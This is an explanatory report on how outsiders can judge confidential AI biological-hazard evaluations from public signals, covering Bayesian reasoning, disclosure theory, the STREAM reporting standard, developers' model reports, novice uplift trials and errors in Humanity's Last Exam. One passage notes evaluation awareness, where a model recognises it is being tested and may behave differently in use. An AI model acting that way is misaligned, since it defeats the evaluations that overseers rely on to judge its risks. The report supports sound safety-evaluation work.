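# What Outsiders Can Infer About Confidential AI Safety Evaluations from Public Signals

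## What a confidential evaluation is and how a public signal counts as evidence

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, as do some governments and a few independent organisations. A hazard evaluation tests whether an AI system could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers describe some of this testing in a model report, which they publish with a new model and which is often called a system card or model card. They keep the rest private. An evaluation is confidential when the evaluator withholds some or all of the tasks, methods or results.

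Legislators, journalists, customers and other researchers have to judge tests they cannot inspect. They rely on public signals, which are anything outsiders can observe that might indicate the quality of a test. In a few fields, someone eventually examines the confidential records, as inspectors do with financial audits and regulators do with drug trials, and can then check how good the signals were. This has happened only partly for AI, so it matters that outsiders reason correctly from the signals they have.

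### How developers test for hazards

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three main evaluation methods: automated assessments, expert red-teaming, and human uplift trials.

In an automated assessment, the evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions and a program marks the answers. Some sets are multiple choice. Others ask for open-ended work, which a second AI model often grades against a rubric written with experts. These assessments cost little, and an evaluator can run the same one on later models. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, says the drawback is that automation leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score. A model may correctly answer every multiple-choice question about a virus and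 still be no help to a beginner whose experiment has just failed.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model and judge what they obtain. This catches things that no exam question anticipates, but it relies on the opinions of a few people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside reading of the public evidence on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the tests involving people may have drawn on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could do with a web search. Without that baseline, they don't measure the model's own contribution.

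Uplift trials measure something that exams and red-teaming cannot, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. This difference is called uplift. One group works with the model, a control group works with ordinary resources, and the evaluator compares their results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) covers all three methods, including an uplift trial in virology. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the card, gives mean scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for people who had the model in its agentic form, which can carry out many steps by itself. The drawback of uplift trials is that they need many participants and take a long time.

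All three methods depend on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability. A model that refuses a question or misreads its format scores zero, even if it knows the answer. In a hazard test, this makes a dangerous model look safe. Testers therefore often need versions of a model that the public never gets. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio worked with several variants of OpenAI's model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards.

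Elicitation can also make a score too high. If testers adjust their prompts on the same questions they later report, the score reflects the adjusting as well as the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using a few items for exploration, about 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for a final score, with nobody looking at that last group until the tuning is over. Its members rank failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and outsiders can't detect it from the published score alone.

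### Why evaluators keep things back

Some of the secrecy is clearly justified. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's federal industry department, treats openness as the default, with exceptions. A question set about weapons may contain correct answers about how to make them. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show readers how to do the same.

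Another exception concerns tests that publication would spoil. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, so later models tend to have seen published questions before being tested on them. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan gives this as its reason for keeping benchmark items private. Publishing the underlying data would also spoil OpenAI's Bio-Probe test. According to the system card passage reproduced in Turner (2026), *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the company collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support.

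Protecting trade secrets is a less public-spirited reason. Details of a test can show competitors what a model can do and how its developer got it to do it. National security is another reason, since a government that knows which weapons questions matter most has cause to classify them. Developers may also want to avoid embarrassment if the test was thin or the result was bad. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) observes that developers can curate model cards selectively and benefit from concealment where no enforceable rule prevents it. Nobody cites embarrassment as a reason for withholding anything, because a more respectable reason is always available.

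It helps outsiders that each legitimate reason for confidentiality justifies withholding only certain information. For dangerous question sets, ISED advises evaluators to withhold the questions but publish how they built and validated the set, along with descriptive data and perhaps some harmless synthetic examples. The danger of publishing a question about nerve agents, for example, does not justify withholding the number of questions in the set.

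### Three things an outsider may want to know

Someone who asks whether an evaluation is good may be asking whether the evaluator reported it well, conducted it well, or reached a true conclusion. People often confuse these questions, which causes problems.

Good reporting means that a reader can tell what the evaluator did. ISED's minimum includes the purpose, the method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Its example of uncertainty is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74 to 89, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. STREAM, a standard for reporting hazard tests in model reports, covers only the quality of the reporting, and a developer can report a poor test well. A red-team write-up might list every prompt, answer and expert's credentials, but if the test had no baseline, a reader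 still couldn't tell whether the model added anything to a web search.

Evaluation quality is how well a test measures the hazard it is meant to measure. It includes construct validity (whether the score tracks the ability in question) and external validity (whether the result holds outside the test). Outsiders may learn almost nothing about an excellent test. For example, a government laboratory might run a careful trial, classify it and release only one sentence about it. Such poor reporting would not make the trial any less careful.

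Whether an evaluation's conclusion is true is also separate from whether the test was sound. If a developer puts ten badly chosen trivia questions to a small, weak model and declares it harmless, the conclusion is correct even though the test is worthless. A sound test can also mislead readers once it is out of date. In 2025 the organisation Active Site ran a laboratory trial in which AI models failed to give novices much uplift. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice. The trial may have measured mid-2025 models well, but a reader who applies its result to late-2026 models may be wrong.

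Even a careful test can also mislead because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, since the model may behave differently in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. One successful demonstration is enough to show danger, but even many failed attempts do not quite prove safety, because better elicitation might have succeeded. Developers' wording sometimes reflects this limit. Anthropic, for example, judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not functionally replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require.

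### Four signals and what each is worth

Outsiders mostly rely on four signals. If an evaluator has published a benchmark, they can judge its quality and guess that the private tests are similar. They can also look at who works for the evaluator, read what it discloses about its methods, and check whether anyone else has independently tried to replicate the result, with the same data or new data.

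These signals bear on different questions. Disclosure of methods is part of good reporting, but it is only indirect evidence of a good test. Staff expertise and public benchmarks are evidence about the people who made the test, whose habits may carry over to it. Replication is the most direct evidence that the conclusion is true, but it is also the signal that secrecy weakens most. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report eighteen days later, on 13 November. OpenAI had been developing the model for far longer.

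How far a public signal should move an outsider's opinion depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the signal appears when an evaluation is sound than when it is unsound. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds that the evaluation is sound are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, builds on this to define an observation as good news about quality if it becomes more likely as quality rises. A staff list full of doctorates fails this definition if every evaluator, good or bad, employs people with doctorates, because the ratio is then 1 and the odds stay the same.

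As an example with invented numbers, suppose an outsider begins with even odds that a confidential evaluation is sound. The outsider then learns that its staff have strong credentials, which is true of 80% of sound evaluations and 50% of unsound ones. The ratio of these rates is 80/50, or 1.6, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 1.6:1 and the probability from 50% to about 62%. The gain is modest, even though most sound evaluations show this signal, because half of the unsound ones show it too. Next, the outsider finds a detailed account of methods, which is present in 90% of sound evaluations and 30% of unsound ones, a ratio of 3. If the two signals are independent, the odds become 1.6 × 3 = 4.8, and the probability rises to about 83%.

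To multiply the ratios, one has to assume that among unsound evaluations, those with strong staff are no more likely than the rest to have a detailed methods section, and that the same is true among sound ones. This is doubtful when both signals have a common cause, as money may be. A rich developer can hire eminent virologists and pay for a long technical appendix whether or not the test is sound.

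Two signals are weaker evidence when they tend to occur together in unsound evaluations, as a count of cases shows. With the percentages above, if the signals are independent, 72 of 100 sound evaluations (90% of 80) and 15 of 100 unsound ones (30% of 50) show both, which gives the same odds as before, 4.8 to 1. But if the unsound evaluations with a detailed methods section all belong to rich developers who also have the strong staff, 30 unsound evaluations show both. The odds drop to 72 against 30, or 2.4 to 1, and the probability to about 71%, although each signal is as frequent as before. Having seen the staff, the outsider should count the methods section at a ratio of only 1.5, because the ratio now depends on how often that section appears among evaluations that already have strong staff. If the two signals always appeared together, seeing both would be no more informative than seeing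 one.

This worry applies even to replication, where different people do the work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators to check early runs against developers' published scores and to investigate large discrepancies. This is sensible because a discrepancy often means that someone has set up the model wrongly. But testers who follow the advice look for errors when the scores disagree and may stop looking when they agree, so some of the eventual agreement comes from the procedure itself.

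### What silence shows

Often an outsider has no signal to weigh because the evaluator has published nothing on the point. In 1981, economists studying sellers who know more than buyers reached a strong conclusion about what can be inferred from silence.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing, but may not lie. If a box is labelled "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but cannot misreport it. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

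This process is called unravelling, and Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains it with an example. Students' grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose that only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 is better off revealing theirs too. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, and the students just above that also want to reveal theirs. This continues until only the very worst students have nothing to gain. Applied to hazard evaluations, the argument would mean that an evaluator who says nothing about its test has a terrible test.

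That conclusion is too harsh, because some evaluators are not free to speak. The relevant theory began with company managers. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their firms' future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the explanation that investors cannot tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding bad news, so managers with bad news can pass as uninformed. Smith notes that the same model fits someone who has the information but cannot credibly pass it on. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, formalize this equivalence by treating the cost of disclosure as either zero or infinite. An official bound by a secrecy law corresponds to the infinite-cost case.

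Here is how it works with numbers. Let the quality of evaluations be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let a share q of evaluators be unable to disclose, whatever their quality. Write T for the average quality of the silent. An evaluator who is free to speak does so only if its quality is above T, since otherwise it does better by being taken for an average silent one. The silent are therefore a mixture of two groups: a share q with average quality 1/2, and a share (1 − q)T with qualities between 0 and T, which average T/2. The average of the mixture has to equal T itself:

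T = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q)T × T/2] / [q + (1 − q)T]

This rearranges to (1 − q)T² + 2qT − q = 0, and the positive solution is T = √q/(1 + √q).

When q = 0.25, T is 1/3. A quarter of all evaluators are silent because they must be, and another quarter because their quality is below 1/3. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart. When q = 0, T is 0, as in Grossman's empty box example. As q approaches 1, T approaches 1/2, the average of all evaluations, and silence becomes uninformative.

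The result also gives a likelihood ratio. An evaluation counts as sound here if its quality is above 1/2. With q = 0.25, silence occurs in 25% of sound evaluations and 75% of unsound ones, a ratio of one third. An outsider who gave an evaluation a 50% chance of being sound should therefore lower that to 25% after observing silence. The results for other values of q are below.

| Share of evaluators who cannot disclose | Average quality of the silent | Probability that a silent evaluation is sound |
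|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 5% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 25% |
| 49% | 0.41 | 35% |
| 81% | 0.47 | 45% |

A few people with a duty of secrecy make it much easier for others to hide by staying silent. If 1% of people have this duty, the average for everyone who stays silent is 0.09, rather than the zero that unravelling would produce.

All of this assumes that disclosure is truthful, free and verifiable. Grossman counts a statement as disclosure only if it can be checked. A doctor's medical school and class rank qualify, but "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" does not. Much of what developers write about the rigour of their testing is closer to the second kind of statement. When disclosure has a cost, the standard result in Smith's lecture is that the marginal discloser's quality exceeds the average quality of those who stay silent by exactly that cost. With the same even spread of quality and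 nobody under a duty of secrecy, a cost of 0.1 keeps everyone below 0.2 silent. Trade secrets and the staff time needed for a public write-up both act like such a cost.

The argument also assumes that evaluators' inability to disclose is unrelated to quality. For hazard tests the two may well be related, because the most realistic weapons test is probably the most dangerous one to publish. If the evaluators who cannot disclose average 0.7 instead of 0.5, then at q = 0.25 those who stay silent average about 0.43 instead of 0.33. Milgrom's version also requires that the audience can detect withholding, but outsiders who do not know that a developer ran a test cannot hold its absence from the model report against anyone.

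The last assumption is that the audience draws the sceptical conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of model reports get hardly any feedback, since they seldom learn what a withheld test contained. So in practice they are more likely to infer too little from silence than too much, although applying the pure theory would lead to the opposite error.

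Later events can also make silence more informative. Jung and Kwon point out that if investors learn bad news from another source, and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, the managers reveal that they already had that information. Similarly, a developer that says nothing about a test, suffers an incident, and then promptly publishes reassuring results from before the incident would reveal that it had been withholding them.

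The share q can differ between facts about the same evaluation, which is probably the most useful lesson of the model. Nearly every responsible evaluator is unable to disclose the text of a question about enhancing a virus, so q is close to 1 for that text. Hardly any are unable to disclose the number of questions or the number of experts who checked the answers, so q is low for those facts. A developer that will not publish its virology questions therefore gives outsiders no reason to think less of them, but one that will not say how many there were belongs near the top row of the table.

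## Biological-weapons tests as AI developers describe them in public

The biological weapons section of a model report usually names several tests, gives a score for each and ends with a judgement about risk. The amount of detail it gives about the tests is a signal that outsiders can read without special access, and researchers began to measure it systematically in 2025.

### What STREAM grades

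The most detailed standard is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, not red-teaming or uplift trials.

Its 28 criteria fall into six groups. A report should explain which threat a test bears on, state what score would show that a model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and describe a typical question. It should give the number and format of the questions and say who or what marked the answers. On elicitation, it should identify the exact model version, the active safeguards and the techniques that testers used. It should give scores with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. It should also compare the results with human performance or explain why it doesn't. On interpretation, it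 should state the overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, and how long staff had to consider the results before release. Some criteria apply only to tests marked by people and others only to tests marked by software, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

A developer could do well on STREAM without publishing hazardous details. It can instead show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement that it has seen them. Scorers then treat the relevant criterion as met.

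As McCaslin and colleagues say, all of this assesses only the reporting. A report earns credit for stating how often its graders agreed, even if they rarely did.

Some criteria are still better evidence about the test than others. A developer with a private test can report expert scores only if experts have taken it, and agreement between markers only if at least two of them marked the same answers. This work also improves the test. Any developer can state a model version or count its questions, so these details hardly separate good testing from bad. A total score hides this difference because it counts an expert baseline the same as a version number.

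### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could object before the scores became final. The three reports came out before STREAM did, so no company could have written its report to fit the checklist.

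| Report | Criteria at least partly met | A detail it gave | A detail it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for one protocol test, 8 of 22 for a long-form biorisk test | How and why OpenAI changed the format of the protocol test | Confidence intervals on a virology test |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test | Expert scores on the virology test | A sample from a private set of weapons questions |
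| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Confidence intervals on the virology test | Expert scores on the virology test |

Counting the best mark on each criterion, the three reports together fully met eight of 23 criteria, partly met another eight, and did not meet the remaining seven. No single report did as well, so each company could have improved its report by copying the others. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion.

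Small gaps in what a developer reports can change what readers conclude. OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about laboratory protocols, in a format with one correct option per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better. The test's makers later recommended a harder format, in which the model must select every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

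Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken the harder format of that test. The Opus 4 report described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge but showed none of them, so readers could not tell whether they tested factual recall or planning. Sample questions are most useful for private tests like this one, since anyone can look up a public benchmark.

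These scores probably make the industry look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues deliberately chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, and some other companies had published too little to score.

Nobody appears to have published a STREAM scoring of a 2026 model report. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 has sixteen pages on biology, and the passages that Turner reproduces would earn some credit under STREAM. For the Bio-Probe test, OpenAI gives the number of items, the answer format and the source of the correct results. For EUREKA-Bench, in which the model invents methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, it explains that accuracy and novelty are graded separately. But OpenAI labels both tests exploratory, which suggests that they had little influence on its judgement of risk. Details about such tests are less useful to an outsider than the same details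 about the tests that determined that judgement.

### Eight developers compared

A few months before the STREAM scoring, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the latest reports from eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* As far as Ho and Berg could tell, four of the developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about whether they had run biological tests. Meta reported that it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no details.

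For the other three, Ho and Berg counted how many of the tests were benchmarks, which they defined as closed questions marked by software. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the tests at Anthropic (four of ten), 50% at OpenAI (two of four) and 80% at Google DeepMind (four of five). The counts include private question sets, so the share that outsiders could look up may be lower.

Readers can examine sample questions from public benchmarks and even find errors in them, but models soon score too high for the benchmarks to remain useful. By June 2025, models were close to the maximum on two of the three most common public sets. On the third, the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored about 44%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% in their own specialities. In its report, Anthropic called this test saturated because its model had outscored the experts. Ho and Berg thought this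 was probably a mistake, since a test on which scores can still rise that much can still be used to distinguish between models.

Models have since improved. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026 and found that they exceeded every expert score on its fixed-question tests, though results on longer tasks were less conclusive. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer provided any information, but a harder group still did, and recent models had gained most on difficult tasks that may matter for real risks. An average over a whole benchmark can hide such gains because the easy questions raise every model's score.

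Ho and Berg argue that a model with low benchmark scores probably adds little risk, if its testers elicited its abilities properly, but that high scores leave open whether a model is dangerous, because benchmarks omit so much of the real task. As scores rise, benchmarks can therefore no longer be used to show that a model probably adds little risk, the one use for which they were fairly reliable.

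Ho and Berg concluded that outsiders knew so little about the remaining tests that they had to rely on the companies' own claims. Their main example is Anthropic's trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at a total uplift of five times this baseline, or a score of 125%. If scores stopped at 100%, the highest possible uplift was four times, so even a model that gave perfect help would have stayed below the threshold.

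The report also mentioned a "raw uplift" of 0.8 without explaining how it related to the multiple. Ho and Berg suggest that raw uplift might be the gain divided by the score with the model. That definition gives (125 − 25)/125 = 0.8, and in general a multiple of m gives 1 − 1/m. It makes the two thresholds consistent, but both still require a score of 125% on a scale that ends at 100%. If raw uplift were the plain difference between the groups, the required score would be 25% + 80% = 105%, which is also impossible.

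The puzzle would disappear if the marking scheme allowed scores above 100%, but Anthropic did not state the range. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the fault lay in the test or only in the write-up. Stating the range would not help anyone build a weapon, so fear of helping terrorists does not explain the omission.

### From results to conclusions

Readers who accepted every score in these reports would still have struggled to derive the companies' conclusions. OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and o3 matched or beat the experts on three of the four tests it reported. OpenAI nevertheless placed o3 below its threshold for high risk and did not say what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet help consistently or completely at the bottleneck stages of weapons work,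 but the scores it published came from six multiple-choice tests, which are poor evidence on that point. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than Opus 4, was safe enough to release without the stricter protections. It listed thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones it had based its decision on.

Developers have a partial defence for withholding some details of their tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which reflects the early thinking of the industry body's member companies, sorts information into three tiers by who should receive it. The public should get the research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, the main findings, the limitations and a sample question with the hazardous parts removed. Trusted networks of officials, researchers and other developers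 should also get full threat models, detailed methods and the detailed interpretation of results. Only the few parties who need them should see private datasets and specific vulnerabilities.

By this standard, developers may withhold most of their elicitation methods, though the Frontier Model Forum reports that many experts want these made public. The standard does not justify leaving out sample questions. The tiers are least helpful on the reasoning from scores to risk, because they reserve its details for trusted networks. The public would see the results and the conclusion but little of the argument connecting them. The Forum also reports that some experts think a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which would narrow this gap.

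That view helps to explain why Ho and Berg, who found the tests weak, still thought Anthropic "largely justified" in its decision about Opus 4. Anthropic turned on stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, not because it claimed to have shown that it was. Reasonable doubt is enough for such a decision, but concluding that a model is safe takes stronger evidence. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* similarly argues that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than wrongly restricting a harmless one. The same thin evidence can therefore justify Anthropic's caution about Opus 4 without justifying the favourable verdicts on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.

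### Whether openness goes with better testing

Most of these criticisms concern the companies that published the most. Outsiders could do the 125% calculation only because Anthropic had published a baseline and a threshold. Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear thresholds for individual tests, so nobody could do the same for them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, Anthropic's entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 notes that the company ran no tests for chemical risk. Reviewers can't identify specific gaps like this when a developer publishes nothing. Databases of test results have the same limitation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system that combines published results from many sources, covers only reported results, and its creators expect the missing ones to differ systematically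 from the rest.

Counting faults is therefore the wrong way to compare developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers would find a fault in 20% of a sound developer's tests and in 60% of an unsound developer's. One developer describes ten tests, and reviewers fault three of them. The likelihood ratio is

(0.2³ × 0.8⁷) / (0.6³ × 0.4⁷) ≈ 4.7

so an outsider who began at even odds should now put the chance that the developer is sound at about 83%, despite three embarrassing findings. A developer that described no tests would have a clean record, but if a quarter of evaluators are unable to disclose, the earlier calculation gives it a 25% chance. The example assumes that faults occur independently and that the developer described all its tests. If it picked the ten best out of thirty, three faults would look much worse.

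A link between fuller disclosure and better testing is harder to establish. In spring 2025, Anthropic published the most about its tests and also reported the widest range of them. It was the only one of the eight to say it had run uplift trials on its current models. This is mild evidence of a link, but a company that tests widely and reports little would look the same to outsiders as one that hardly tests. Funding may also explain part of the pattern, since it pays for both testing and disclosure.

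STREAM may become less informative as developers learn to use it. In spring 2025, a company that reported how closely its markers agreed had presumably thought about marking, but once a checklist exists, a company can assign someone to fill it in the week before release. The criteria that require real work should stay informative longest. For example, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of a pre-release model across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, registered more than 2,000, checked each one by hand and ended with 527 usable red teams. Such details would not help a terrorist, and a developer that had not done the recruiting would have to lie to supply them.

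### Novices in the laboratory

Even when a developer fully describes a text-based test, readers learn only how well the model answers questions about laboratory work, not how much it would help someone do the laboratory work that making a weapon requires.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people without biological training on eight text and computer benchmarks. Those who had models were about four times as accurate as those who did not (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy did the written tests over two months, and 47 with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks.

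The largest laboratory trial found a much smaller effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience for the Active Site trial. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series, the same systems whose reports Reed and colleagues had scored. They ran without safety classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

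That outcome was success in all three core tasks. Four people with models achieved it (5.2%), as did five people without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. Models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 69% of the model group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that a person with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, a range that includes both a lower likelihood of success and more than a doubling.

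Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few participants finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is reasonable evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one. A 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory also found no significant difference, but it had only ten participants.

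The trial left out hurdles that a real novice would face, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But a determined person could spend more than the trial's eight weeks and might use a model better. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image to one, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

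Luca Righetti is an author of STREAM, the scoring by Reed and colleagues, and the laboratory trial. The developers' industry body also helped fund the trial. Blinding and advance registration protect the trial against bias, but outsiders should not treat the three works as findings from three independent groups.

The result surprised experts who had watched benchmark scores climb. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk afterwards (METR, 2026); the report's author helped run the trial. The trial also gives some support to the developers' verdicts on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4, at least for novices. Those verdicts may have been right even though the developers' reports did not show why.

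It is less clear why high scores did not carry over to lab work. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and can hardly learn from text. If this is the main obstacle, better scores on text tests should make little difference to novices. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice and novices could not recognise it, in which case a more accurate model could help them much more.

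Rodriguez and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation when they re-examined one task that combined planning on a computer with work by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. This suggested a lack of manual skill, but many of the 56 had requested a mix of correct and incorrect materials. According to their notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate was 41%. This is an upper estimate, because some of the others might have failed by hand anyway. Even so, much of the failure happened at a stage that text tests can cover and where newer models do better.

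Readers therefore can't use the trial to set a fixed discount on benchmark scores, and the right discount for novices has probably shrunk since mid-2025. Uplift also doesn't translate directly into danger. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

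SecureBio suggests using trials to learn which benchmarks to trust. Researchers would record where models misled participants, find or write test questions about the same mistakes, and check whether models that do better on those questions also help people more in the laboratory. Developers could then run the questions on every new model. METR proposes new trials about twice a year for a similar purpose. It puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, less than its estimate of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a common public benchmark. Time and staff are scarcer than money. The trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while the participants were working.

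Trials of novices also leave out experts, who may need the least help. METR expects studies of expert teams to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no standard measure of success for designing a new weapon.

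## Humanity's Last Exam and what a flawed public benchmark says about private tests

Outsiders cannot read a developer's private weapons questions, but they can read public benchmarks written by the same people or people like them. If a public benchmark contains many wrong answers, the private tests may too. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is a good case for working out when that inference holds, because outsiders found errors in it and its makers have described their procedure in enough detail to trace where the errors probably came from.

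### How the makers built the exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the exam in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Its organisers were the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers. Leading models were already scoring above 90% on popular older benchmarks, and the organisers wanted questions that those models would get wrong. Both organisations and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the procedure in a *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

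Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for every contributor whose question they accepted. Contributors had to test each question on several leading models before submitting it. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve the questions, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

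The reviewers focused on whether a question was precise and had a single answer. They did not have to check the contributor's rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is hardly enough to find the relevant papers for a question that draws on someone's own laboratory work.

### The dispute over its answers

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, tested its agents on the exam's chemistry and biology questions and found some official answers puzzling. It used experts in both fields and its own AI tools to check the answers and rationales against published research. In July 2025 it reported that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions in these subjects had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. It also released a smaller set of vetted questions, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last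 Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

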